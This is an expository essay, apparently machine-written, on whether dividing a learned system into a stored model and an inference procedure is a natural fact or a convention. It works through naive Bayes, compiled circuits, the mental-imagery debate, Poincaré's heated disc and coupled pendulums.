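# Is the division of a learned system into a model and an inference procedure a natural fact or a convention?

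## What it means to divide a learned system into a model and an inference procedure

Computer scientists often describe a question-answering system as having two parts. The *model* is stored content about the world, such as how often influenza causes a fever. The *inference procedure* applies that content to an input, such as a patient with a fever and no cough, to produce an answer. Engineers also use "model" to mean an entire trained artefact, as in "language model". Here, the whole artefact is a *system* (or a *network*, if it consists of artificial neurons), and a model is only the stored content in some description of the system.

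In many systems the division is clear because somebody built it in. A medical expert system, for example, has a file of facts about diseases and a separate program that reasons from them. A trained neural network has no such file. Training adjusts up to billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good, without labeling some weights as content and others as reasoning. People still describe trained networks as having a model and an inference procedure. Either one such description can be true of a network while its rivals are false, or choosing among them is more a matter of convention, like choosing where to put zero longitude.

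### Why people separate knowledge from reasoning

The separation of model from inference procedure is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In 1958 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed building a reasoning system from a knowledge base, which holds what we know, and a reasoner, which uses it to answer questions. McCarthy also wanted the knowledge base to be written in logic, but ordinary logic has no way to conclude that a bird flies and then withdraw that conclusion on learning that its wing is broken. According to Darwiche's *Modeling and Reasoning with Bayesian Networks*, the separation outlasted the commitment to logic and was carried over to systems that reason with probabilities.

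In *Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Koller and Friedman (2009) give practical reasons for separating the model from the inference procedure, using medical diagnosis as an example. A team can improve its model of diseases and symptoms without rewriting the inference algorithm, which can also be used for speech recognition. A human expert can read the model and check it.

Separating beliefs from their use also makes it easy to change one without changing the other. In an example of Darwiche's, a bird is worth $40. One way of catching it costs $30 and always works. Another costs $10, always works on a bird that cannot fly, and works a quarter of the time on one that can. Someone who is 99% sure that the bird can fly should choose the $30 method, which has an expected gain of $10, compared with about 30 cents for the cheaper one. If news of a wounded wing lowers that probability to 20%, the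 cheaper method becomes the better choice, with an expected gain of $24. The same rule for turning beliefs and costs into a choice applies in both cases.

*Algorithm = Logic + Control* (Kowalski, 1979) divides algorithms in general this way. The logic component specifies the knowledge and determines what the algorithm means, while the control component affects only its efficiency.

Most of this is advice about how to build and analyse programs. It gives no reason to expect the same division in systems built differently, as neural networks are. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, regard it as a weakness of large language models that the world model and the inference machine are "one and the same". Their example is the board game Go, which has few rules but needs a very large network to play at champion level. On their account, nearly all of that size serves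 inference. But someone else could describe the same weights as a large stock of knowledge about good positions, and the example gives no way to decide which description is right. A post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), likewise describes trained weights as holding both a compressed view of the data and the extra computation needed to process it, but gives no way to separate the two.

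### The definition and its trivial cases

Let f be the function that a system computes, so that f(x) is its answer to the input x, and let X be the set of inputs under consideration. A *decomposition* of f is a pair (m, I), where m is the model and I is the inference procedure, such that

I(m, x) = f(x) for every x in X.

The model m stays the same from one input to the next. Two systems, or two descriptions, are *behaviourally equivalent* on X if they give the same output for every input in X.

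Every function has at least two trivial decompositions. In one, m is the complete table of inputs and answers, and I looks up the answer for x. This is the extreme case of a *large-model description*, with a great deal of stored content and almost no computation. In the other, m is empty and I is f itself, so all the content is in the procedure. Any number of other decompositions lie between these two. We can encode m and add a decoding step to I without changing the answers. Psychologists debating mental imagery have proved this trade-off between model and procedure in general form.

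So the statement "this network can be split into a model and an inference procedure" is uninformative, because it is true of every network. It becomes a claim that could be false only if we restrict the size of m, the computation the procedure I may use, how I must treat inputs outside X, or how the pair must correspond to the network's internals. A decomposition is *admissible* if it meets the restrictions in force.

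*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) reports that a nontrivial definition of a world model is surprisingly difficult to state. It proposes that a network's internal state "contains" a world model if some intrinsically simple function, such as a linear one, maps that state onto a simplified image of the process that generates the input data. The function has to be simple because a complicated enough one could compute the image from a bare copy of the input, and then every network that preserves its input would contain a world model.

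### Ten symptoms, described in three ways

A small medical example illustrates almost all of the difficulty. A patient either has a disease or does not, and a doctor checks ten yes/no symptoms. Suppose the symptoms are independent once the disease status is fixed, so among patients with the disease, having a fever makes a rash neither more nor less likely, and the same is true among patients without it. Statisticians call a model with this assumption *naive Bayes*.

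The model has 21 numbers. Each of the ten symptoms i has a rate pᵢ among the ill and a rate qᵢ among the well, and the remaining number is the disease's prevalence. Without the independence assumption, the model would need 2 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 2,046 symptom rates instead of 20, according to Mitchell's *Generative and Discriminative Classifiers* (2017).

The inference procedure is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds (the probability of illness divided by the probability of health). The procedure starts with the *prior odds*, which are the odds of illness before any examination. It multiplies them by pᵢ/qᵢ for each symptom that is present and by (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ) for each symptom that is absent. The result is the *posterior odds* of illness.

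Now take logarithms, so that the multiplications become additions. Write xᵢ = 1 if symptom i is present and xᵢ = 0 if it is absent. Then

log posterior odds = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀,

where

wᵢ = log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)),

w₀ = log(prior odds) + the sum over all ten symptoms of log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)).

The *sigmoid* function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), converts log odds a back to a probability. Neal (2013) goes through the same derivation in *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, then observes that one can start from the final formula rather than a probabilistic model and fit the w's directly to patient records. This is called logistic regression. A classic artificial neuron also computes a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, so one sigmoid unit with 11 numbers gives the exact posterior probability for every fully examined patient.

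A table does this too. Ten yes/no symptoms have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and a table that stores one probability for each needs no arithmetic when it is used.

The same function now has three decompositions: 21 numbers with Bayes' rule, 11 numbers with a weighted sum, and 1,024 numbers with a lookup. Storing less doesn't always require computing more. The sigmoid unit stores less and computes less than the naive Bayes model, because it can be used to answer fewer questions. The share of ill patients who have a fever can't be calculated from its 11 numbers, and a doctor who skipped the blood test would have no correct value to enter for x₇.

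### What eleven numbers leave open

If the only evidence about a classifier is its answers for fully examined patients, that evidence fixes the 11 weights but not the whole model. The naive Bayes model has 21 numbers, so ten remain free. Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019) prove in *What to Expect of Classifiers?* that every naive Bayes model corresponds to exactly one sigmoid unit, but every sigmoid unit corresponds to infinitely many naive Bayes models. For any choice of the n symptom rates among the ill, strictly between 0 and 1, exactly one naive Bayes model with those rates matches a given unit.

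One can check this by hand with a single symptom. In model A, the prior odds of illness are 1, and the symptom occurs in 80% of the ill and 50% of the well. In model B, the prior odds are 0.64, and the symptom occurs in 50% of the ill and 20% of the well.

| Finding | Odds of illness under model A | Odds of illness under model B |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom present | 1 × 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 | 0.64 × 0.5/0.2 = 1.6 |
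| Symptom absent | 1 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 | 0.64 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.4 |
| Symptom not examined | 1 | 0.64 |

The two models are behaviourally equivalent for examined patients, and so is every other model in a continuous family. The family contains one model for each value of the prior odds o between 0.4 and 1.6. In each, the symptom rate among the well is (o − 0.4)/1.2, and this and the prior odds determine the rate among the ill. But the models differ on matters of fact. Model A implies that 65% of the population has the symptom, and model B implies about 32%.

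In both decompositions, the odds of illness are 4 times as high with the symptom as without it, and this holds across the whole family. A claim that holds under every admissible decomposition is an *invariant*. The factor of 4 is an invariant of the one-symptom classifier, unlike the claim that 80% of ill patients have the symptom.

The last row of the table breaks the tie. Once patients may arrive unexamined, model A gives odds of 1 and model B gives 0.64, so a wider set of questions can identify what a narrower one leaves free. With one symptom the three answers together pin down all three numbers in the model. With ten, it is enough to ask about patients with no symptom examined and patients with exactly one examined, provided that each symptom has some bearing on the disease. (The last row assumes that a missing examination carries no news of its own. Poole and colleagues, in *Conditioning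 on "and Nothing Else"*, study classifiers that drop this assumption and treat the lack of any further report as evidence.)

The wider questions can be used to choose between model A and model B only if the inference procedure is Bayes' rule in both cases. If the procedure can vary, someone could keep model A and use a procedure that follows Bayes' rule for examined patients and multiplies the odds by 0.64 for unexamined ones. Someone could also use a bigger table. If each of ten symptoms can be present, absent or unexamined, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases, and a table with one entry for each case reproduces every answer without containing any symptom rates. Observing more behaviour therefore narrows the choice of model for a given procedure, but it does not narrow the choice of model and procedure together unless something else rules out the odd procedure and the giant table.

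Khosravi and colleagues needed a single model because they wanted a classifier that could handle missing inputs. In their two-symptom example, two models match the classifier on all four complete inputs, but one gives probability 0.23 to a case with neither symptom and the other gives 0.06. They choose the matching model that best fits a separate set of observations. This rule is sensible, but it relies on data about the population, because the classifier itself gives no basis for choosing between the models.

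The classifier's history does not settle the matter, because either route could have produced the same 11 numbers. The route does affect the result. Neal notes that estimating the symptom rates and deriving the weights from them generally gives different weights from a direct fit to the same data. It also affects how well the classifier works. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, found that the direct fit reaches a lower error given enough data, while naive Bayes can reach its own, higher level of error with much less data.

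### Compilation moves work into storage

The step from 21 numbers to 11 is a small example of *compilation*, in which a program does part of the reasoning in advance and stores the result so that later answers take less computation. Researchers have studied compilation in detail for Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows for direct dependence and, for each variable, a table of probabilities given the variables that point to it. The variables in Koller and Friedman's introductory example are flu, hay fever, the season, congestion and muscle pain. They have 64 joint states, and the network describes the probabilities of all 64 with 17 numbers, where an unrestricted list would need 63.

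The model is small, but computing an answer from it can, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Darwiche's *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* represents the network as one polynomial. The polynomial is exponential in size, but a much smaller arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications, can often compute it. To answer a question, one sets the circuit's inputs to match the evidence and evaluates the circuit once, which takes time proportional to its size.

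How the circuit is arranged makes a difference that its ordinary answers do not show. Darwiche (2022), in *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits*, distinguishes circuits that can only look up values from circuits that can also reason about them. Take two yes/no variables, A and B, and give each possible value a switch: a for "A is yes", a′ for "A is no", and b and b′ likewise. A switch is 1 if its value fits the evidence and 0 if it does not. One of Darwiche's examples multiplies two small tables:

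(a + 2a′) × (3ab + 4ab′ + 5a′b + 6a′b′).

Regrouping the same constants gives another circuit:

a × (3b + 4b′) + 2a′ × (5b + 6b′).

For the four complete inputs both return 3, 4, 10 and 12. Now suppose that B is yes and A is unknown, so that a and a′ are both 1. The right answer is the sum of the two rows in which B is yes, 3 + 10 = 13. The regrouped circuit returns 13. The product circuit returns (1 + 2) × (3 + 5) = 24. It goes wrong because it multiplies two pieces that both mention A, and so combines the factor for "A is no" with entries for "A is yes". Darwiche's name for the property that it lacks is *decomposability*: no multiplication may join parts that share a variable. (A further condition, smoothness, requires the parts that feed an addition to mention the same variables.)

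Do the two circuits contain the same model? They have the same constants and give the same complete answers. An outside program could also get the right sum from the product circuit by feeding it each value of A in turn and adding the results, 3 and 10. The inference procedure would then do the summing that the stored structure does in the regrouped circuit. Telling the two arrangements apart requires inspecting the circuits, because both arrangements give the same answers to both kinds of question.

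*d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026) describes compilation as doing as much of the work as possible in an offline phase, which may be very demanding, and spreading that work over many fast queries later. Compilation can also take a lot of memory. Darwiche's survey ranks families of circuits by how many kinds of hard query they can be used to answer quickly, and circuits in the more capable families are often larger, in some cases exponentially so. Memory also limits which trivial decompositions are plausible. A lookup table for 30 yes/no inputs has more than a billion rows, so as the number of inputs grows, a full table soon stops being a serious hypothesis about how a physical device with limited memory works.

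Training a network resembles compilation. Darwiche remarks that the old divide between offline and online work matches the modern one between training and use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) bases a design on this resemblance, in which a second neural network, the inference machine, learns from samples generated by a world model. The second network is trained once so that each answer doesn't have to be worked out separately. The engineers of such a system divide it deliberately. But if the second network can answer without using the first, its weights must have absorbed a good deal about the world, and the question of how to divide a network into a model and an inference procedure applies to it too.

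### Realism, conventionalism and a view between them

*Realism* is the view that one decomposition, or a narrow class of them, is true of a system regardless of the purpose of the description. A realist about the sigmoid unit would say it is a mistake to describe the unit as applying Bayes' rule to 21 stored numbers, because it stores 11 numbers and adds them up. Realists need to identify a *signature*, an observable feature of the system's behaviour or internals that favours the true decomposition over its rivals.

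*Conventionalism* is the view that several decompositions are equally correct and that people choose among them for convenience. A conventionalist can accept that there are facts about the unit's weights and answers, and that the symptom multiplies the odds by 4, but denies that there is a further fact about where the knowledge ends and the reasoning begins.

On the intermediate view, the division is a fact relative to a stated set of tests, which specifies which inputs count, which changes an experimenter may make to the system, and how complicated a translation between system and description may be. The evidence may single out one decomposition under one set of tests and another under a different set. The symptom classifier fits this view rather well, since under Bayes' rule models A and B give different results only on partial examinations. Still, a toy example worked out by hand is weak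 evidence about networks with billions of weights. An obvious objection is that the view looks like conventionalism if the choice of tests is a matter of taste, and much more like realism if some set, such as every physically possible test, has a special claim.

### Uniqueness, location and change

Arguments over whether a network "really has" a model tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

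Is the decomposition unique? For the sigmoid unit it is not, as models A and B show.

Whether the model and the inference procedure occupy different parts of the system is a separate question from whether the division is unique. They do occupy different parts in the expert system with its file of facts. In the sigmoid unit, no single weight holds the prior odds, because w₀ combines them with a term for every symptom. A division can have a clear location without being unique. The file that contains model A has a definite place on the disk, but one could replace it with a file that contains model B without changing the answer for any fully examined patient. A decomposition could also be the only one that passes every test even though its model is spread across all the weights. The linear-map definition of a world model concerns location, and applying it requires access to the network's internals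 as well as its answers.

The decomposition can be tested by whether it predicts what happens when one part changes. If the disease becomes more common and the prior odds double, models A and B both predict new odds of 3.2 with the symptom and 0.8 without it, and adding log 2 to w₀ makes the sigmoid unit give the same odds. If instead the symptom becomes half as common among the well, both models predict odds of 3.2 for patients who have it, but for patients who do not, model A predicts about 0.27 and model B about 0.36. To update the unit for this change, an engineer must alter both weights by amounts that depend on which model the engineer assumes. No part of the unit represents the symptom's rate among the well, so no edit to the unit counts by itself as a change to that rate.

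The same question arises for much larger networks. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that researchers at Harvard and MIT had trained a language model to give nearly perfect directions in Manhattan. The model could naturally be described as having a street map and a procedure for finding routes on it. If so, closing a few streets should cause only detours. But when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, the model's performance collapsed. This counts heavily against it having both a coherent map and a competent route-finding procedure. The map could still be coherent if the procedure was unable to cope with closures. Ruling that out requires evidence about what the network stores, which a score for its directions does not provide.

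## Mental images and the argument that the division is a choice of coordinates

If you encode a model differently and add a matching decoding step to the inference procedure, you get the same answers. In the 1970s this fact became relevant to a debate among psychologists about what people store when they picture something. John Anderson proved that a theory with one kind of mental storage can predict all the same observable behaviour as a theory with another kind, including how long each response takes. If only behaviour counts, a claim about how the mind stores images is rather like a claim about which coordinates it uses.

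### Pictures or descriptions

Many people report that they have to picture a horse before they can tell whether its knees or the tip of its tail is higher off the ground. Both sides of the 1970s debate about mental imagery accepted such reports but disagreed about what produces the experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, one side held that the mind contains something like a picture, in which spatial relations stand for spatial relations. The other side thought the mind contains something more like a description, made of *propositions*. A proposition in this sense is an abstract item such as ATTACKS(knight, king), which can be true or false, obeys rules of formation and is not tied to the words of any language.

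The picture side had striking experimental evidence. Roger Shepard and his students asked people whether one object was a rotated version of another. The time people took rose with the angle between the two, often linearly, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) describe an experiment in which people learned to draw a map of an imaginary island with seven objects on it, such as a hut and a tree. They then imagined the map, focused on one object and pressed a button when they had mentally scanned to another. They took longer when the objects were farther apart. Distance made no difference for another group, who imagined the same map but only had to decide whether an object was on it and did not have to consult the image.

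Zenon Pylyshyn, the best-known critic of inner pictures, objected that an inner picture needs an inner viewer, whose own vision then needs explaining. He also thought that people take longer to scan longer distances in an image because they know that looking across a longer distance takes longer, and they act this out when an experimenter asks them to imagine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that is awkward for the picture side. People took longer to scan between places marked as 80 miles apart than between places marked as 20 miles apart, although the distances on the map were the same. Pylyshyn attributed the delay to what people know, while Kosslyn attributed it to the medium that holds the image, so they were partly arguing about where stored content ends and the machinery that uses it begins.

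### Anderson's proof

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that neither side could win with behavioural evidence alone, because such evidence always bears on a representation together with some process that uses it. Pylyshyn had made the same point and proposed studying the pair (representation, process). This pair resembles the division into a model and an inference procedure, but differs from it because the image that someone rotates is a temporary state, and only the remembered letter or map stays the same from one question to the next.

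Anderson divides what happens between a stimulus and a response into three operations. *Encoding*, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal state. *Transformation*, T, turns one internal state into another. *Decoding*, D, turns an internal state into a response. With one transformation, the response to S is D(T(E(S))).

Suppose a rival theory has internal states of a different kind, with its own encoding E\*. The proof needs a map f that assigns each state in the original theory its own state in the rival, with no two sharing one. The inverse f⁻¹ must be computable, and the map must agree with the encodings, so that E\*(S) = f(E(S)) for every stimulus S. Anderson calls this condition the *preservation of internal distinctions*, meaning that stimuli encoded as different states in the original theory are also encoded as different states in the rival.

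The rival's other operations can then be defined as

T\* = f∘T∘f⁻¹ and D\* = D∘f⁻¹,

where ∘ means "after", so that one reads from right to left. To transform a state, the rival converts it into the original format, applies T and converts the result back. Its response to S is

D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) = D(f⁻¹(f(T(f⁻¹(f(E(S))))))) = D(T(E(S))),

because each f⁻¹ undoes the f next to it. The same cancellation works for any number of transformations in a row.

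Suppose one thermometer stores temperatures in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, so f(c) = 1.8c + 32. If T is "add 10", then T\* is "convert to Celsius, add 10, convert back". A stored 68 becomes 20, then 30, then 86. But the second device can get the same result by just adding 18. T\* can be much simpler than the recipe that guarantees it exists, and Anderson warns against inferring that the rival must be clumsy because the recipe is.

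f∘T∘f⁻¹ is the formula for rewriting an operation T in new coordinates. In linear algebra, a matrix A that acts on vectors becomes PAP⁻¹ when P translates the vectors into another coordinate system. Anderson agreed with people who feel that the difference between two theories becomes almost meaningless once their operations match in this way.

Matching the reaction times requires an extra assumption. The two theories go through corresponding states in the same order, so their times agree if each step of T\* takes as long as the corresponding step of T. But the recipe replaces each operation of T with three, so if a step of T takes 20 milliseconds, T\* has to convert, transform and convert back in the same 20 milliseconds. Anderson assumes that the operations of T\* are faster. He adds that knowledge of the brain might rule out such a speed-up, but psychologists didn't have that knowledge.

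The theorem is also narrower than a conventionalist might like. Since f pairs states one to one and keeps their order, it changes the format of the stored content but not the number of steps. It can't turn a description with a small model and twenty steps of inference into a table that gives the answer in one step. In a footnote, Anderson suspects that the choice of processes is similarly free, because changes in E and D can offset a change in T, but he doesn't prove an equally general result.

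### Turning the letter R

Anderson worked through an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the picture version, the internal state is a grid of 1s and 0s that shows which squares are filled. E copies the stimulus into the grid. T repeatedly turns the whole pattern by a small angle about its centre until the letter is upright. D compares the result with a stored upright R and outputs "yes" if the two are close enough.

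The propositional version describes an R as five straight lines and a half-circle, with propositions for their lengths, for the angles between them and for the points where they meet. It also gives the direction of each point from a fixed point on the stem. These directions, in degrees counterclockwise from due right, are the only things that change when the letter turns. (The column for the mirror image follows by reflecting the letter from left to right.)

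| Point on the letter | Upright R | R after a 10° turn | Upright mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the stem | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Start of the curve | 63 | 73 | 117 |
| End of the curve | 0 | 10 | 180 |
| Foot of the stem | 270 | 280 | 270 |
| Foot of the leg | 315 | 325 | 225 |

The map f is a program that reads the grid and writes the propositions. Following the recipe, T\* would draw the letter from its description, rotate the drawing and describe it again, but it only has to add 10 to five numbers. D\* can compare the directions with the stored ones, and a mirror image doesn't match because its leg points to 225 instead of 315. In both versions, a letter tilted by 120° needs twice as many small steps as one tilted by 60°, so both give the straight line that Shepard found.

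A description doesn't have to turn gradually. It could replace one angle with another in a single step, and Kosslyn and the psychologist James Pomerantz had argued in 1977 that a half-turn should be especially easy, since left and right just trade places. Anderson's answer to this objection is that a picture in a computer doesn't have to turn gradually either. Calculating a 180° turn of the grid takes no more work than calculating a 1° turn, so a theorist of either kind has to add the restriction to small steps by hand. The straight line is evidence for small steps, which both pictures and propositions can take.

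He found the same habit across the field. People explain data that have some property by positing a representation with that property. He asks whether we should assume a mental representation of a swarm of bees when someone reports that their mind is swarming with ideas.

### What the critics rejected

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. Hayes-Roth rejected five claims as fallacies: that behaviour cannot distinguish between rival theories, that an invertible function links their corresponding states, that propositional theories deserve equal credit because they can account for the data behind image theories, that propositional descriptions are parsimonious, and that image theories are useless for research until somebody specifies their operations.

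The objection about the invertible function is the most serious, since without f there is no T\*. Anderson's own paper contains an example where no such function exists. A chart of the distances between some cities can be drawn up from a map, but many maps fit the same chart because it does not fix which way is north. A person who remembers that Boston is north of New York must therefore have stored more than the chart. Behaviour can thus rule out a theory in which too little information is stored, but if Anderson is right, it cannot distinguish the map from a chart with the missing directions added.

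Kosslyn and colleagues objected to giving the two kinds of theory equal credit, because image theorists had predicted the results and propositional theorists had patched their theories afterwards. In one of their tests, people checked whether a cat has claws or a head. Claws are more closely associated with cats, but heads are bigger. People who consulted an image found the head faster, and people not told to form one were faster with the claws. This result counted against one specific propositional theory, in which imagining something small means activating fewer items on a list of its properties. The theorem guarantees that some other propositional theory fits the result, but that guarantee would never have given anyone a reason to run the experiment. Anderson replied, fairly it seems, that "small images are grainy" is also an added assumption about pictures. The credit therefore belongs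 to a picture theory together with its processes.

Pylyshyn attacked Anderson's argument in 1979, although both men had criticised the idea of inner pictures in 1973. Pylyshyn (1988), a later talk published in *Rules and Representations*, sets out the disagreement. Two theories are *weakly equivalent* if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* only if they also posit the same cognitive steps. Pylyshyn imagines two theories that predict the same reaction times, one from an equation and the other from the number of operations performed. Any psychologist would prefer the second.

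He also rejected the comparison with physics. Nobody asks whether Newton's or Hamilton's formulation of mechanics is the true explanation of a planet's orbit, because physicists do not claim that the planet contains the notation. Cognitive scientists can claim that a person's head contains the rules in their theory. If each rule is meant to correspond to something in the head, a theory with 40 rules and a theory with 30 describe different systems, even if the two sets of rules have the same consequences. Finding that people gain or lose the 40 rules one at a time could be evidence for the first theory.

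The example with the two predictions doesn't damage the theorem, because Anderson's rival theory goes through a matching series of states instead of taking its times from an equation. The theorem's weakness is the speed-up, which requires three operations in the time of one. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* reports that Pylyshyn regards relative complexity, or how demanding one task is compared with another, as the main kind of evidence for choosing among programs with the same behaviour. But this evidence can reveal the speed-up only if we already know which operations are basic and how demanding each one is. Pylyshyn calls this the functional architecture of the mind, and the two sides couldn't agree on it.

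Anderson defended his result in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most observers came to see the equivalence as a not very interesting special case of the Duhem–Quine thesis, which says that people can make any theory fit any evidence if they are free to add whatever further assumptions they need. This is more a reason to find the theorem uninteresting than to think it false, but it suggests that the interesting question is which further assumptions to allow.

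### Evidence that Anderson would accept

Anderson thought that seeing whether a brain operates on pictures or on propositions would settle the matter, but the physiology of 1978 could not come close to showing this. Researchers knew that the right half of the brain does better on spatial tasks and the left half on verbal ones. But Anderson pointed out that both halves could be storing propositions, with those about visual matters on the right.

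Later brain research provided more direct evidence but did not end the dispute. In *Seeing and Visualizing*, Pylyshyn argues that even if all the neurophysiological claims for inner pictures were true, examining a mental image would still be very different from perceiving a display. Looking inside a system therefore does not guarantee agreement if people disagree about what would count as a picture.

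Anderson's other candidates were parsimony and efficiency. A theory with a single store needs only one set of laws if the same laws govern memory for words and for scenes, but it starts to look contrived if the laws differ. Efficiency favours several codes. The programming language INTERLISP has lists for symbolic structures, arrays for spatial data and strings for sequences, because lists alone could do all three jobs only far more slowly. Anderson found it natural to expect a well-designed mind to have three codes for the same reason, though he admitted that parsimony favoured one.

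He thought neither criterion would reveal whether a code is pictorial. At best, psychologists might learn how many codes there are, but not what any of them is like. This conclusion is curious because it treats the number of parts as a fact and the format of each part as more or less a matter of choice.

### The heated disc

Physics has an older and more respected version of the argument. In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), the mathematician Henri Poincaré imagined a world that is hottest at the centre and colder toward the edge, and in which everything shrinks as it cools. In a flat version of this world, a disc of radius 1, a measuring rod at distance r from the centre is 1 − r² times as long as it is at the centre. The inhabitants notice nothing because they shrink along with their rods.

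They measure a circle halfway to the edge, at r = 0.5. Rods there are three quarters as long as they are at the center, so the circumference comes out as 2π × 0.5/0.75, or about 4.19. Along the radius the rods shrink only gradually, and the measured radius is about 0.55. The circumference is therefore 3.81 times the diameter, instead of the 3.14 in school geometry. The inhabitants can conclude either that rods keep their length and space is curved, or that space is flat and the temperature distorts their rods. Both conclusions predict every measurement correctly.

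The philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this into a general argument in 1928. *Space-time Philosophy Reconstructed via Massive Nordström Scalar Gravities* (2015) gives his equation as

g′ + F = g,

where g′ is the geometry that the instruments show, g is whatever geometry somebody prefers, and F is a *universal force* that makes up the difference. Choose any g, and subtraction gives the F to go with it. In Anderson's theorem the choice of representation plays the part of g, and the compensating process plays the part of F.

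Ordinary heat is not a universal force, because it expands copper more than glass. Measuring rods made of the two materials would give different measurements, and the inhabitants would discover the heat. *Spacetime Conventionalism Revisited* (2023) explains that Reichenbach's argument requires all materials to expand equally, in which case no difference remains between a field of heat and a geometry.

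The comparison with universal forces helps the conventionalist here. Anderson's theorem establishes only that behaviour can't reveal the format, and he allowed that a look inside the head might. No measurement could reveal a universal force, because it affects every possible instrument in the same way. When two descriptions agree on every possible measurement, it is at least tempting to call them one theory in two notations, and the conventionalist wants to say this about decompositions. But the comparison holds only for decompositions that agree about the internals of the brain or neural network as well as its outputs. Two decompositions that agree on all the outputs may still differ over what happens in between, like the rods of copper and glass.

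Hilary Putnam thought that much of the conventionalism about geometry was trivial. People could have used "length" for some other quantity, just as they could have used "cat" for dogs, but nothing about cats follows from that. He argued that once the words have their meanings, the requirements on physical theory as a whole, such as coherence and simplicity, leave much less to choose than Reichenbach supposed. Michael Friedman objected in *Foundations of Space-Time Theories* (1983) that the flat-space description makes unnecessary assumptions. It posits a flat geometry that no instrument detects, and a force solely to explain why instruments don't detect it. The curved geometry requires neither and helps to explain other things, which Friedman took as a reason to believe in it.

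Friedman's complaint applies to a rival theory that has to convert, rotate and convert back, but not to the example of the letter R, where the propositional theory adds 10 to five numbers and the picture theory has to move every filled square. If surplus machinery counts against a description, it may count more against the picture theory.

What one accepts as a force also matters. James Weatherall and John Manchak, in *The Geometry of Conventionality* (2013), required the universal force to act like a force in standard physics. They found that such a force can compensate for a change of geometry in Newtonian gravitation but not in general relativity. *Conventionalism in general relativity* (2026) points out that some conventionalists need to claim only that for any given geometry, at least one other would work equally well. So the amount of convention depends on the theory and on the restrictions,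 much as it did for the symptom classifier.

### Two pendulums and a spring

A realist can grant every change of coordinates and still have a good answer. Hang two identical pendulums side by side and join them with a weak spring. Let x₁ and x₂ be the distances of the two weights from their resting positions. For small swings without friction,

x₁″ = −ω²x₁ − κ(x₁ − x₂)

x₂″ = −ω²x₂ − κ(x₂ − x₁).

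The two strokes stand for acceleration, ω² is the strength of gravity divided by the length of the string, and κ is the stiffness of the spring divided by the mass of one weight. Each equation contains both x₁ and x₂, so neither can be solved alone.

Now describe the same pendulums by the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂. Adding the two equations cancels the spring terms, and subtracting them doubles the spring terms:

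s″ = −ω²s

d″ = −(ω² + 2κ)d.

Each equation contains a single unknown, so each can be solved without the other. Most coordinates don't separate the equations this way. If u = x₁ + 2x₂, for example, then u″ = −ω²u + κ(x₁ − x₂), and the last term can't be written in terms of u alone. Among the weighted sums of x₁ and x₂, only multiples of s and d satisfy equations that contain no other unknown.

If the first pendulum is pulled 2 centimetres to one side and released while the second hangs at rest, the first swings less and less while the second swings more and more, until the second has nearly all the motion. Then the process reverses. Someone who uses x₁ and x₂ has to explain this exchange, but someone who uses s and d does not, because s and d both start at 2 and each swings with constant amplitude at its own rate. If κ is a tenth of ω², d swings about 9.5% faster than s. After about five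 swings the two are exactly out of step, so x₁, which is half their sum, has almost stopped moving.

All these coordinates give correct predictions, so in that sense we can choose freely among them. But whether s and d separate depends on the pendulums and the spring. If the pendulums had different lengths, a different pair of weighted sums would separate, and with a more complicated spring perhaps none would. The two rates of swinging are invariants. A realist about models can similarly hope that, although many decompositions reproduce what a network does, only one or a few divide it into pieces that make sense separately.

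The example also gives the conventionalist some support. Without the spring (κ = 0), every pair of coordinates separates, including x₁ with x₂, s with d, and u with x₁. No pair is preferred, because the pendulums are identical and unconnected. Even with the spring, s and d are best for explaining undisturbed motion, but someone who wants to catch one of the weights needs x₁, and a finger that stops one pendulum changes both s and d. Whether a division is natural seems to depend partly on what the experimenter will do to the system.

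### Does a model have to be a separate part?

Exact separation is rare outside textbooks. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described a looser and much more common condition, *near-decomposability*, in which the interactions among a system's parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures within a room even out in hours, but differences between rooms last for days. Someone studying a room over an hour can therefore ignore the neighbouring rooms, but over a week needs to consider only their average temperatures.

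The weakness of the links is a fact about the building. Anyone can measure how much heat gets through the walls, and renaming the rooms won't change it. Some coordinates can hide the rooms. If we describe the building by arbitrary mixtures of temperatures from all over it, everything seems to depend on everything else. But we can still claim that some simple coordinates reveal the weak links. The claim has to be restricted to simple coordinates because, by a theorem about neural networks, unrestricted translations can map any network to any algorithm.

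The pendulums show that a system can have more than one good division of this kind. When the spring is weak, x₁ and x₂ are almost independent for a swing or two, so someone interested in the next second can treat the pendulums as separate. Over a minute this approximation fails badly, but s and d remain separate.

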